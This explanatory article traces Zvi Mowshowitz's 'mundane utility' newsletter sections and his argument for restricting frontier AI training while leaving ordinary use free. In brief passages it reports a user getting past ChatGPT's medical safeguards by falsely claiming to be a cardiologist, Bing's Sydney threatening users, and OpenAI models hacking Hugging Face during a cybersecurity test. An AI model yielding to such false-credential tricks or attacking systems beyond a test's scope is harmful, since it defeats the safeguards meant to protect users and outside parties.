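# Zvi Mowshowitz's "mundane utility": separating AI's everyday benefits from its largest risks

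## What does "mundane utility" mean, and where did the phrase come from?

"Mundane utility" means the practical value people get from artificial intelligence in ordinary work and life, considered apart from whether AI will transform or end civilisation. The phrase is associated mainly with Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer whose blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, has carried a numbered weekly roundup of AI news since February 2023. Nearly from the start, the roundup has had a section called "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility". A language model is a system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Mowshowitz later added a companion section, "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility".

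Mowshowitz came to AI from outside the research field. He played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and entered its Hall of Fame in 2007. The biography accompanying *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, lists work as a trader, game designer and startup founder. In *AI #1*, the first post in his weekly series, he called himself an amateur and expected people who knew more to correct some of what he wrote. The series has since passed its 190th edition. He now publishes at least five long posts a week, and the show notes to *Pick Your Poison*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, call him "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle".

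Mowshowitz uses "mundane utility" in contrast to much larger possibilities, such as transformative AI and existential risk. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy or civilisation fundamentally. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. People who worry about that risk watch frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and worry even more about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Mowshowitz is one of them, and he calls the concern "notkilleveryoneism". In AI #1, where he spelled it "Don't-Kill-Everyoneism", he complained that people who said "AI safety" usually meant stopping a chatbot from saying something racist. He thought that was a real but different problem, and wanted a name for his own concern that nobody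 could confuse with it.

### The first uses

The earliest known use of the phrase, in AI #1, concerns a chatbot that had frightened people. In February 2023, Microsoft was testing the chatbot, code-named Sydney, in its search engine Bing. Users posted conversations in which it threatened them or insisted that the year was 2022. In a long exchange with a New York Times reporter, it declared its love and told him he was unhappy in his marriage. Microsoft responded by limiting users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day, and by stopping the chatbot from talking about itself.

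Mowshowitz wrote that the ban on self-reference was the work of the "Fun Police" but "shouldn't interfere with mundane utility". He was harsher on the five-message cap, because people doing real research would lose their context and have to start over. The daily cap would force heavy users to ration their questions or send them back to Google. In this first appearance, the phrase works as a test of whether people can still do what they came to do after a product changes. They could under the ban on self-reference, but not under the five-message cap.

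"Mundane Utility" already appears as a heading further down the same post, over a discussion of whether chat would replace the search box. Mowshowitz did not yet have access to the Bing chatbot, so this was a forecast. He liked the idea of a search engine that keeps track of earlier questions and responds to what a person wants. He also saw drawbacks: a list of links is often quicker to scan than sentences, advertising would be harder to fit in honestly, and websites would object to supplying the content without getting the clicks. He was most bothered by hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently, because users would have to verify everything. He pointed to a test on recent news in which 7 of 15 answers contained inaccurate information.

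Sydney's outbursts fill much of the post but hardly count under this heading. Mowshowitz wrote that if the chatbot develops an attitude, the user can restart the chat, and he called this an "acceptable issue." But he thought fixing problems under this heading could add to the larger danger. He believed he knew some fairly easy ways to reduce hallucinations and declined to describe them, reasoning that they would either work, in which case publishing them would speed up AI progress and so raise the risk of catastrophe, or not be worth publishing.

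The phrase appears once more in the post, in a passage on jobs. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that the major economic gains had already arrived. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that AI was "rapidly advancing, as is its mundane utility", and that people had barely begun to adapt to what they already had. He guessed that Copilot, an AI programming assistant, would make him more than 20 per cent faster if he were writing a lot of code. The guess shows him treating mundane utility as a quantity that grows and could in time show up in economic statistics.

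It is uncertain whether Mowshowitz coined the phrase. No earlier use by him or anyone else has turned up, but both words are common, so someone may well have combined them before. He had also published several posts on AI before the series began, including one on the day ChatGPT was released, and the phrase could easily have appeared in one of them.

The phrase took its lasting form within weeks, when the second weekly post, in March 2023, used the full heading "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility". Mowshowitz gathered advice there on planning a business with ChatGPT, such as asking it to list costs or market segments but not to make projections. He passed on a suggestion from Ethan Mollick, who writes guides to using AI, that people get better prose by giving the model notes on a draft than by rewriting the prompt and starting again. He also included, with some amusement, an "innovation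 pastor" who made up to $3,000 a week producing pitch decks with the chatbot's help.

At the end of that month, in the fifth post, he applied the phrase to Bard, Google's new chatbot. He judged Bard much less capable than GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already outdated. If asked why the winner of a presidential election had lost, it would accept the premise and make up reasons. Yet for his own "mundane utility purposes", he found that "it often does fine". It had current information, often understood what he wanted, used a calculator without prompting, and helped his eight-year-old son with homework. He could fool it with logic puzzles, but he could fool almost any human that way too, and he didn't normally try to.

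Usefulness depends on what a particular person wants done, and it can diverge from capability. A more capable model can also be less useful. In *AI #197*, from late 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then the latest frontier model, as having the intelligence but having gone backwards on many forms of usefulness. He was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model.

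### How the posts carry the distinction

Mowshowitz ordered his weekly posts to separate AI's everyday uses from its largest risks. In the second post, he told readers that the early sections covered shorter-term developments and their practical implications. The middle sections covered longer-term questions and the danger that AI would destroy everything of value in the universe, and the last two contained other news and jokes. Mundane utility was item 7 of 22, among the practical sections. By the fifth post, the list had grown to 31 items, of which 22 were "mostly" about capabilities and seven "mostly" about safety and notkilleveryoneism, with the jokes still at the end.

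The division has exceptions. The second post puts scams and faked media, which Mowshowitz files under the joking name "Deepfaketown", among the longer-term dangers, and the fifth puts them among the capability developments. They fit badly in either place because they are everyday-sized harms. The practical block of the second post also strays into catastrophic risk, when a passage on China's enthusiasm for chatbots turns into an argument that Chinese censorship might be excellent news for avoiding catastrophe, since it would slow Chinese companies down and force them to work on making models obey rules.

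The order has still lasted. *AI #64*, a May 2024 post subtitled "Feel the Mundane Utility", began with the paired sections, went on through faked media, jobs and regulation to "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone", and again ended with the jokes. On 3 December 2026 Mowshowitz still had both mundane utility headings at the top of his contents list. The separate sections let readers skip to the part they care about. They also let him recommend a product in one section and oppose the race to build its successors in another, which matters a good deal in arguments over policy.

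### What the two words mean

Mowshowitz does not appear to have formally defined the phrase. This is a little surprising in AI #1, which he wrote to be accessible to newcomers and where he defined other terms in lay language. He probably thought the words explained themselves. The definition at the start is therefore based on how the phrase is used, and both words in the phrase can be misread.

"Utility" here means usefulness, in the sense in which a dishwasher is useful. The word also has a technical sense, common in decision theory and in writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In that literature, according to the glossary entry *Utility* (2015), the word always refers to a goal that an artificial agent holds. The agent has probabilities for the consequences of its actions and a numerical measure of how much better one outcome is than another.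 In standard notation, it ranks each action $a$ by its expected utility, the sum over possible outcomes $o$:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Such an agent can weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. If a gamble has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit of utility and a 1 per cent chance of losing 50, its expected utility is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. If the possible loss is 200, the expected utility falls to −1.01 and the agent declines.

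Mowshowitz uses "utility" in this technical sense in AI #1, where he imagines a search engine with no goals or "utility functions" gradually gaining control of the future. Mundane utility involves no such function. When he reports that a chatbot is good for homework, he is not assigning that benefit a number to weigh against the chance of extinction.

"Mundane" here means ordinary, not trivial, as a passage in AI #64 shows. In it, Mowshowitz discussed Alaska Airlines, which used AI to optimise its flight paths and fuel use. He noted that this was AI in general and not a language model, so the phrase covers more than the section's heading suggests. The article he cited put the savings for 2023 at 41,000 minutes of flying time and half a billion gallons of fuel. He suspected a misprint, and he was surely right, because those figures come to about 12,000 gallons for every minute saved, roughly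 a thousand times what a single-aisle airliner burns in that time. The intended figure may have been half a million. His argument, which did not depend on the number, was that a few such wins could pay back development costs that look absurd, because "even small improvements are often worth billions". He gave no calculation, so the sentence is better evidence of what he means by "mundane" than of what the improvements are worth.

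Recent entries describe even larger tasks. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "Rewrite all your legacy code" first under mundane utility. Legacy code is old software that companies depend on and hesitate to change.

Mowshowitz distinguishes mundane AI from transformative AI most clearly elsewhere in AI #64, in a reply to the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt had warned that AI servants would make everything easier for children, who would then never learn to do anything hard. "Actually transformative AI is another story," Mowshowitz replied, but he was very much an optimist about "mundane AI, making life easier in mundane ways". He called generative AI, even in its current form, the greatest educational tool in history. In this usage, mundane AI is AI that makes life easier in ordinary ways, and mundane utility is the good people get out of it. Mundane AI can also do harm, and that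 harm counts as mundane too. In the same reply, he worried about children falling into a "dopamine loop", an AI version of social media or addictive phone games, though he expected them to cope after a period of adjustment.

Mowshowitz doesn't set a precise upper limit on what counts as mundane. He comes closest to giving a number in AI #1, which describes a "soft takeoff", a gradual arrival of AI that remakes the world, as bringing economic growth of at least 10 per cent. He did not quite intend this as a threshold, but if it were one, an enormous amount of value could still count as mundane. Size is also an unreliable guide to whether a use of AI is mundane. The edition that opened its mundane utility section with legacy code began with a warning from Anthropic, in the documents for its public share sale, that AI might imminently speed up AI progress dramatically. Writing software is plausibly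 a large part of both kinds of work. A company that has an AI replace its old payroll system is getting mundane utility, but using the same skill to build the next AI belongs with the things he fears.

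## What do the two recurring sections record, and how good is the evidence?

For its first few weeks the series had no regular section for failures. *AI #3*, from March 2023, has only "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility". *AI #4*, which followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4, lists cool things the new model could and couldn't do, but it makes this comparison for that model only and keeps "practical applications" separate, under the mundane utility heading. *AI #5*, at the end of March, calls the mundane utility section "A continuing series" but still has no matching section for failures. "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" was running by late April, so it first appeared during that month.

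Mowshowitz still uses both headings, though not in every edition. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 19 November 2026, had only the "Don't" section, with two entries. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published a week later, had only the "Offer" section, and the 3 December edition had both again. The gaps are poor evidence about AI, because he was leaving for a holiday when he published the first of those posts and catching up after it when he published the second.

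### From search queries to whole codebases

The tasks in *AI #13*, from May 2023, are mostly small. Mowshowitz found that the less he knew about a subject, the more a chatbot helped him compared with Google. He hadn't dared to let an AI feature build automations in Zapier, a service that links other applications, though some commenters had found it harmless. Ramp, a company that helps businesses control spending, claimed that its GPT-based tools could cut a customer's expenses by 3 per cent by analysing receipts, comparing deals and using what other customers had paid to negotiate prices. Mowshowitz pointed out that negotiation would become less lucrative as prices became common knowledge, since sellers could no longer quietly charge different buyers different amounts. Part of what a customer saves this way is money that a supplier loses, so the full saving isn't a gain to the economy.

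A year later, in AI #64, the entries had shifted to professional work. One covered a paper on automating part of social science by having a language model propose diagrams of what causes what in human behaviour, then test them in simulated conversations between models. Mowshowitz thought "how to automate social science" was too grand a description, but saw no reason why the method shouldn't produce plausible hypotheses. Another entry covered Atomic Canyon, a company that planned to feed 52 million pages of documents to an AI so that it could write nuclear power plants' compliance paperwork, which Mowshowitz hoped another AI would read.

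The biggest tasks in the late 2026 posts are projects that would once have occupied a department. Mowshowitz reports in AI #193 that Cisco, the networking company, plans to have two people rewrite 98 per cent of its legacy code within two years. The same section describes how Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had Claude filter 43 million comments spanning 20 years down to 6,454 recommended videos in about two hours. A person who gave each comment five seconds would need some 30 working years, though Claude may well have used shortcuts instead of reading every comment.

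Small uses still appear. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has an entry about getting good recommendations for fantasy novels, and *AI #193* has a joke about asking AI for the tupperware that best fits a mini-fridge. The largest uses have become more ambitious, though some are still only plans. Cisco's and Atomic Canyon's plans are evidence of what companies now think is worth attempting.

Few of the entries are research. A rough count of AI #13, AI #64 and AI #193 gives 19 entries under "Offer". Two of these, both in AI #64, are academic papers. Four more describe plans or hopes, such as augmented-reality glasses that would let cats think they were chasing birds. Most of the others are personal experiences, social media remarks, company claims and jokes. The "Don't" sections of the same editions have about seven entries in total, including one paper.

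### The many ways of not being useful

In AI #13, the "Don't" section contains only things that models do badly, as its heading suggests. Scott Lincicome, a trade policy analyst, had written that he would take AI seriously once it stopped suggesting exclamatory replies to his work messages. Mowshowitz sympathised, because whenever he asked for tweet-length text he got "useless drivel and hashtags".

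By AI #64, people often missed out on AI's benefits because they didn't know what models could already do. Mowshowitz quoted the political commentator Matthew Yglesias, who had met another parent in Washington who didn't think AI-written high school essays would be a concern while their children were at school. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, had asked policy specialists there why they were sceptical. Many told her that ChatGPT had no common sense and would give walking directions to the moon if asked. They often had a much weaker or older model in mind.

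In November 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that the main reason people miss out on mundane utility is "I am not using AI", and that the interesting question was why. Ryan Petersen, who runs the freight company Flexport, had asked a large European logistics firm how it was using AI. The firm said it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, the elected bodies that give employees a say in workplace changes. Petersen found the answer odd, since he had not asked about cutting jobs. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he still sometimes came across Fortune 100 companies with no coding agents. These are anecdotes too, but several people in different positions described the same slow uptake.

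Other entries fit neither pattern. When users complained that their allowance on Grok Bot was running out quickly, Elon Musk replied that serving it cost unsustainably more than it earned, so the limit was financial. Mowshowitz complained that AI puts far too much text on each slide by default, but also that people ask for slides too early. He advised them to decide what they want to say first, after which the AI can do the rest. AI #195 adds, in one line, that nobody wants AI-generated podcasts, even though the technology may be able to produce them without trouble.

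The other entry in AI #195 makes sense only if "utility" means usefulness to the person using the app. Mowshowitz linked to a programmer who had reverse engineered TikTok and found dozens of AI models in it, drawing on every piece of information the app could gather from a phone. Those models presumably serve TikTok very well. Two weeks earlier, he had put recommendation systems that favour the user over the platform under "Offer", which is consistent with that reading.

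Elsewhere the sorting is loose, and a tally of the two sections as points for and against AI would misclassify several items. The first item under "Offer" in AI #13 is a complaint that Bing's chatbot favoured Microsoft's own MSN news so heavily that it spoiled what would otherwise have been its best use for Mowshowitz, finding news and sources. A later item describes a test in which a model "corrected" every departure from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, including changes that were not errors, because it was matching a familiar text and not checking the argument. In AI #64, items favourable to AI appear under "Don't", including a paper in which Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that AI emits between 130 and 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page of text than a human writer.

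The sections also leave out much that belongs in them. In AI #13, Mowshowitz wrote that a tool for editing pictures by dragging parts of them around would be "insanely great mundane utility" if it worked as well as the examples, but he put this in a section on image generation. The same section included a Google app that used AI to describe images to visually impaired people. By late 2026 he had separate headings for AI agents, product upgrades, education and new mathematics, which covered material that might once have gone in the mundane utility section.

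### How cases reach the list

AI #64 includes a story from the technology blogger Robert Scoble about a friend who was seeing a cardiologist. The friend gave ChatGPT his ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and got around the chatbot's safety restrictions by claiming to be a cardiologist. Scoble said ChatGPT's reading matched the doctor's word for word. Mowshowitz remarked on how easy the lie had been and did not discuss the reading's accuracy. The story is weak evidence about accuracy. It is second-hand, it concerns one patient, and Scoble did not say what the finding was, so the match could be on something very common. Above all, nobody knows how many other people uploaded an ECG that week and got a wrong reading.

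The missing number is the denominator, the count of all attempts, and without it a collection of successes can give a badly wrong idea of the success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in a fraction $r$ of attempts, and that people are $k$ times as likely to post about a success as about a failure. Then

$$\text{share of successes among posts} = \frac{rk}{rk + (1-r)}$$

If $k$ is 10 and the model succeeds half the time, about 91 per cent of the posts will show it succeeding. If it succeeds only one time in ten, 53 per cent still will. The real value of $k$ is unknown and surely varies. It is probably below 1 for absurd failures, since people enjoy posting those, so the "Don't" section can mislead in the same way as the "Offer" section, but by making the model look worse than it is.

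Mowshowitz then selects again from what he happens to see. In *AI #3* he warned that he might have to cut more if the news didn't slow down, and in *AI #64* he said he had dropped a number of important developments for lack of time. The length of the section therefore doesn't measure progress. "Offer" had about seven entries in *AI #13* and three in *AI #193*, although the models became much more capable in between.

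The people whose cases are included are also unusual. Patrick McKenzie, who received the fantasy recommendations in *AI #192*, is a prolific writer on software and finance. He told Claude to consider what he would probably like and had probably read already, and he attributed the good results to models having "a handle on you", either from the internet or from earlier conversations. A model can learn a lot about McKenzie from the internet, but someone who has published nothing would have to supply that information in conversation. Selection can also hide benefits, because the people with the most to gain may be the least likely to post about them. McKenzie observed in *AI #13* that people with poor search skills are more likely than others to do better with a chatbot than with Google, but rarely take part in debates about AI.

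Mowshowitz's comments correct some of the errors. The title of one of the two papers under "Offer" in AI #64 stated that people could not distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test, in which a judge converses with an unseen partner and guesses whether it is a person. Mowshowitz objected that judges could tell the difference to some extent, because they labeled GPT-4 human about half the time but labeled actual humans human well over half the time. He thought the bigger news was that the older GPT-3.5 did essentially as well as GPT-4. The judges were apparently not responding to the quality of the model, and he suspected that the very short exchanges explained much of this. Such comments improve the entries he chooses, but they can't supply the cases that nobody posted.

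The best early evidence on usefulness in the series appeared in *AI #3*, under "Market Perspectives" rather than the mundane utility heading. It came from an experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, who gave 444 college-educated professionals paid writing tasks matched to their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, time taken fell by 0.8 standard deviations and quality rose by 0.4. A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread, and a rise of 0.4 would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 66th percentile. Weaker writers gained the most.

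Two weeks later, though, only 33 per cent of those given ChatGPT were using it. Participants also rated it much less useful for their real work than for the experimental task, a gap that a list of striking successes would not have shown. Noy attributed the gap to the chatbot's lack of detailed knowledge. Mowshowitz thought the task had not captured the real difficulties, and suggested that ChatGPT was good at generic answers and that generic judging rewarded them.

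### A large claim, and what a list can show

Mowshowitz's boldest claim in these sections is that generative AI is already the greatest educational tool in history. He made it under the "Don't" heading and offered no data. The closest support in the entry is a comment from John Pressman, who said he would have learned far more as a child if he'd had ChatGPT to get him through the first stage of a new skill, when adults don't want to help. Kendall Cotton, also quoted there, expected children to keep competing at hard things, much as Cotton's schoolmates had competed to get around the school's security settings and play online games in the library. Both comments draw on childhood memories, and Pressman's is about a tool he didn't have as a child.

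Noy and Zhang's experiment can't supply the missing evidence, because it measured what people produced while they had access to ChatGPT. A pupil can use ChatGPT to hand in a better essay without learning anything. To test the claim, researchers would have to give an AI tutor to a random half of a group of students and later examine everyone without it. They would also need to record how much each student used the tutor, since most of Noy and Zhang's professionals were not using ChatGPT two weeks later. Even an excellent result wouldn't prove the "in history" part of the claim, which would also require comparing AI with earlier tools such as the printed book.

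Mowshowitz's claim is most plausible for someone like the young Pressman, who wants to learn and has nobody to ask. As a description of what AI had done for students in general, it went well beyond any evidence he gave.

A curated list is still good evidence for some questions. One genuine case is enough to refute a claim that AI cannot do something, and in AI #64 many of Cotra's policy specialists were making such claims about models they had not tried. Many of the entries are also easy to repeat. Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask for a fantasy novel and find out within a few chapters whether it works as well for them as it did for McKenzie. The Cisco plan is harder to repeat, but it has deadlines. Mowshowitz reported that the lead engineer had four weeks and unlimited use of the models to show that the rewrite was possible, and the company should know by about the end of 2028 whether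 two people managed the other 98 per cent of the job.

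## What does separating everyday benefits from catastrophic risk do in the AI debate?

The separation lets Mowshowitz hold both that AI is already very useful and that the companies building it should slow down, views that people often treat as conflicting. His interview with Cognitive Revolution began with a "mundane utility check", in which he said AI editing had finally become good enough for him, and later turned to the need to slow frontier AI development.

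He does not appear to have written out the argument that joins the two views. Pieced together from posts between 2023 and 2026, it has four steps:

1. Current AI is useful and is becoming more so.
2. The gravest risks come from systems more capable than the ones people now use.
3. So the usefulness does not refute the risk, and the risk is no reason to deny the usefulness.
4. So governments can restrict the training of frontier models and leave ordinary use largely free.

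Mowshowitz explicitly makes the claims about usefulness, capable systems and regulation. The point about what usefulness can and can't refute is inferred from his replies to opponents.

### Conceding the benefits

The clearest example is his reply to Peter Goettler, chief executive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Goettler had written an essay warning that overregulation could kill the next technological revolution, and Mowshowitz went through its arguments in *AI #132 Part 2* (2025). He answered the point that language models offer mundane utility with "why yes they do" and moved on. He also granted that Cato's usual case against regulation is mostly correct in most contexts. But he rejected Goettler's complaint that regulators wrongly assume AI to be dangerous, because he thought creating minds that may soon be smarter than our own could hardly fail to be dangerous.

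Mowshowitz's concession that today's models are useful does little to weaken his argument about catastrophic risk. Their usefulness affects how much people would lose if AI were restricted, but it is no reason to think that people could control a far more capable model. If anything, it is weak evidence that they couldn't. Mowshowitz thinks the danger comes from capability, and a model that can rewrite a company's software is more capable than one that can't.

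Mowshowitz's real disagreement is with people who expect AI to stall, or expect smarter systems to be as manageable as present ones. He wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 post, that sincere disputes about AI policy usually come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will do. Dean Ball, for instance, thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with "even moderate prudence". Mowshowitz thinks this is because Ball doesn't expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in the form Mowshowitz does. Past alarms also lead to doubt about the risks. A short blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), points out that the people at Anthropic were worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now seems quaint. That is a fair reason to distrust their timing, but it is weak evidence that no later model will be dangerous.

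Goettler also argued that the future of AI is too uncertain for comprehensive regulation. Mowshowitz replied that this would be true of rules "targeting mundane utility, as in going after use cases". But he wrote that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its allies favour regulating use cases, while people worried about catastrophe warn against it. His reply has some force, because officials have to guess how lawyers will use chatbots in order to regulate them in law offices, but don't have to do so to regulate very large training runs.

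Mowshowitz was harshest on the claim that rules based on model size or computing power favour large firms over newcomers with more efficient methods. He called it a "zombie lie", because such rules exempt small, efficient firms. He is right about newcomers who stay below the threshold. But Cato's argument does apply to a newcomer trying to build a frontier model, which would have to pay for compliance out of much lower revenue than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz had already accepted this disadvantage in *AI #13*, writing that "in this one case I'm pretty into shutting out the little guy".

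His last complaint was that Goettler never said which regulations he opposed. Cato has since left more room for agreement. After the 2026 midterm elections, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for light-touch rules that would address core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

### Regulating training and leaving use alone

The use of this distinction in policy goes back to May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published *Governance of Superintelligence*, which Mowshowitz quoted in full in *AI #13*. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Companies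 and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The three judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies, and did not want to "water down the focus" on the dangerous ones. Altman compared systems below the threshold to solar panels, which need little regulation, and those above it to nuclear plants.

Mowshowitz called the framework an excellent place to start and complained that nobody seemed to be drafting the law. He quoted a proposal for the threshold from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. The threshold would cover any system containing a number that took more than about $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to produce, counting all the earlier computation it depended on. By Dalrymple's count, GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion fell below the threshold and GPT-4 exceeded it.

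A fixed line of this kind weakens with time. *AI #13* takes its subtitle from two new papers on algorithms, and Mowshowitz worried that if progress came mainly from openly published tricks, "there's no stopping it". Suppose that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After $t$ years, a training run of size $C$ will match one that would have needed

$$C \times 2^{t}$$

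at the start. After four years, a developer could stay just under the line and match a model that once needed sixteen times as much computing. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would eventually reach the kind of model that people use for ordinary work.

Brian Chau, another commentator quoted in the post, expected the rules to go wrong sooner. He thought the US government would treat any application of AI as development, and would end up subsidising research while restricting public access. In his view, that would destroy the economic benefits and do nothing to stop AGI. Mowshowitz answered that Altman had been clear about restricting training and allowing new uses for small models. This only partly answers Chau, since Mowshowitz wrote in the same post that regulations never turn out the way anyone would want.

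### Mistakes people can recover from

Another reason Mowshowitz treats many everyday harms separately is that society can survive getting them wrong at first. In the week of *AI #13*, news outlets reported a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon as real, and the S&P 500 share index fell about 30 points in minutes before rebounding. In China, a scammer used a faked voice and video to pose as a man's friend and take about $600,000. The victim alerted his bank quickly and recovered about 81 per cent of the money.

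Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, put scams, influence operations and online proof of personhood at the harder end of AI policy because rival companies and platforms would have to agree on standards that users might dislike. Mowshowitz put the same problems "clearly on the easy end". People can ask a caller something that only their real friend would know, and platforms have good reason to build defences. If the first attempts fail, people can try others, and "flailing" for a while almost certainly won't kill everyone. But he thinks aligning very capable systems has to work on the first try.

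He thought the Pentagon image was a nearly ideal warning, because the lesson was clear and people lost only money. The contrast with alignment is convincing for a single scam or hoax, but less so for Brundage's worry that the problems are connected. Brundage asked how anyone would solve the other problems if nobody knew what was going on and democracy was breaking down. Trial and error depends on people recognising errors, so if faked media badly damaged that ability, an everyday harm would make a catastrophe harder to prevent.

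### The same models do both

The same general models bring both benefits and dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI captures the power of cognition and so, much like the human mind, can do great good and great harm. Mowshowitz noticed a small example in 2023, when he hoped a photo-editing tool would be of great everyday use but thought it would probably also produce deepfakes that were harder to spot.

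OpenAI's Astra models are a larger example. When Mowshowitz wrote *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had just invoked its "critical" risk threshold for Astra and locked the model down, though Altman still meant to release it soon. By December, Mowshowitz was judging a later model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra, by how useful it was. A dangerous model can therefore stop being "more capable than the ones people now use" within months.

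The argument holds up better if it distinguishes between activities rather than between models. Mowshowitz mainly wants to restrict the training of more capable systems, and in the August post he treated the release of finished ones as a separate question. OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed only after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Mowshowitz still seemed content to see GPT-5.6-Cyber released, provided it had never trained with the board active. The episode supports his emphasis on training, because the problem arose inside the company and a rule about customers' uses would not have covered it.

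### Everyday revenue and the next model

Customers who pay for help with ordinary work also help fund frontier training. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology companies, sees Anthropic as warning about an AI race that it is winning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public, while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. That is roughly a quarter of the world's annual output, so Anthropic could hardly capture much of it without taking on a large share of ordinary paid work. Investors who believe the figure have an obvious reason to finance better models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks worse.

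Mowshowitz has accepted since his first weekly post that usefulness and danger can grow together. But the point about revenue is a fairly weak objection to his policy. A binding limit on frontier training would break the link wherever the money came from, and companies could keep selling their existing models. The post on GPT-2, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, treats these continued sales as grounds for suspicion, since a pause would be convenient for a company still taking in billions of dollars. The sales also mean that the leading companies could probably afford a pause.

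The objection is stronger against the personal habit of using AI while opposing the race. Mowshowitz wrote in December, in the same post where he reported mostly using Claude, that it would be "kind of insane to keep trying to build" a superintelligence without a good plan for even an aligned one. Until governments impose a limit, any money he pays Anthropic goes to a company that is trying to build one. One subscription makes almost no difference, and he could hardly review these models without using them, but neither point does much to excuse his readers if millions of them follow his example.

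### When ordinary work becomes AI research

Coding is part of both ordinary work and AI development, so Mowshowitz puts similar abilities under different headings. Early in 2026, the mundane utility section of *AI #151* already included research, opening with the mathematician Terence Tao. In *AI #153*, he kept an item about code in that section but saved the automation of AI research for a separate post.

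By late November, Mowshowitz was summarising the mundane utility section as "Breakthroughs everywhere", but he covered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in a separate post. A week earlier, he had given OpenAI's research acceleration its own section, two places before one on pausing. In the same edition, he warned that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued. He has no stated rule for where he places these topics, but he seems to consider what the work could lead to, not just how difficult it is.

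A law needs a clear rule for separating everyday uses of AI from catastrophic risks, even if a newsletter doesn't. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a pause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces further improvements, would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting it run experiments and select the best results. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. Lorica thinks catastrophe is unlikely and prefers to govern applications within each industry under existing law, which is nearly the reverse of Mowshowitz's approach.

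Some people who fear AI self-improvement accept that it has no sharp beginning. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says that partly automated software engineering is already a weak form of it. Hammond expects a difference in kind once AI handles the whole research process. He predicts that advances as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which had been taking three to six months, would then happen at least once every 24 hours.

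Lorica finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate their internal models before using them to develop successors, though he asks who would set the standard. Such a rule would affect a few frontier developers and not a bank's programmers. But it would regulate a use of AI, which Mowshowitz warned against in 2025. The policy step therefore needs an exception for building more capable AI. Amodei's five principles for legislation already include something similar, a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

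### What slowing down would cost

Slower progress at the frontier would also delay some benefits, which Amodei takes seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Even so, he wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and expects that progress "will still seem fast". In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he described the trade as accepting 9 per cent annual growth instead of 10 and buying insurance against the risks.

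Over ten years, an economy growing at 10 per cent a year becomes about 2.59 times as large, and one growing at 9 per cent about 2.37 times. The slower economy reaches 2.59 times its original size about 13 months later. Most people would barely notice the delay, but someone with a fatal illness might not live through it.

Whether a delay is worth it depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose that it postpones AI's benefits by $T$ years, that a catastrophe would destroy $L$ years of them, and that the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by $\Delta p$. Counting only those benefits, and leaving out the people a catastrophe would kill, the delay pays if

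$$\Delta p > \frac{T}{L}$$

If $L$ is 50, a one-year delay has to lower the probability by more than 2 percentage points, and a ten-year delay by more than 20. Nobody has a reliable estimate of $\Delta p$, and a badly designed slowdown might not reduce the risk at all.

In 2026, employees of frontier AI companies were among those who signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the means to slow AI development later if necessary. One of them, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at about 40 per cent. He thought few other outcomes would do more than temporarily delay AI's potential. Ball also signed, but had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, almost all the signatories want better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027.

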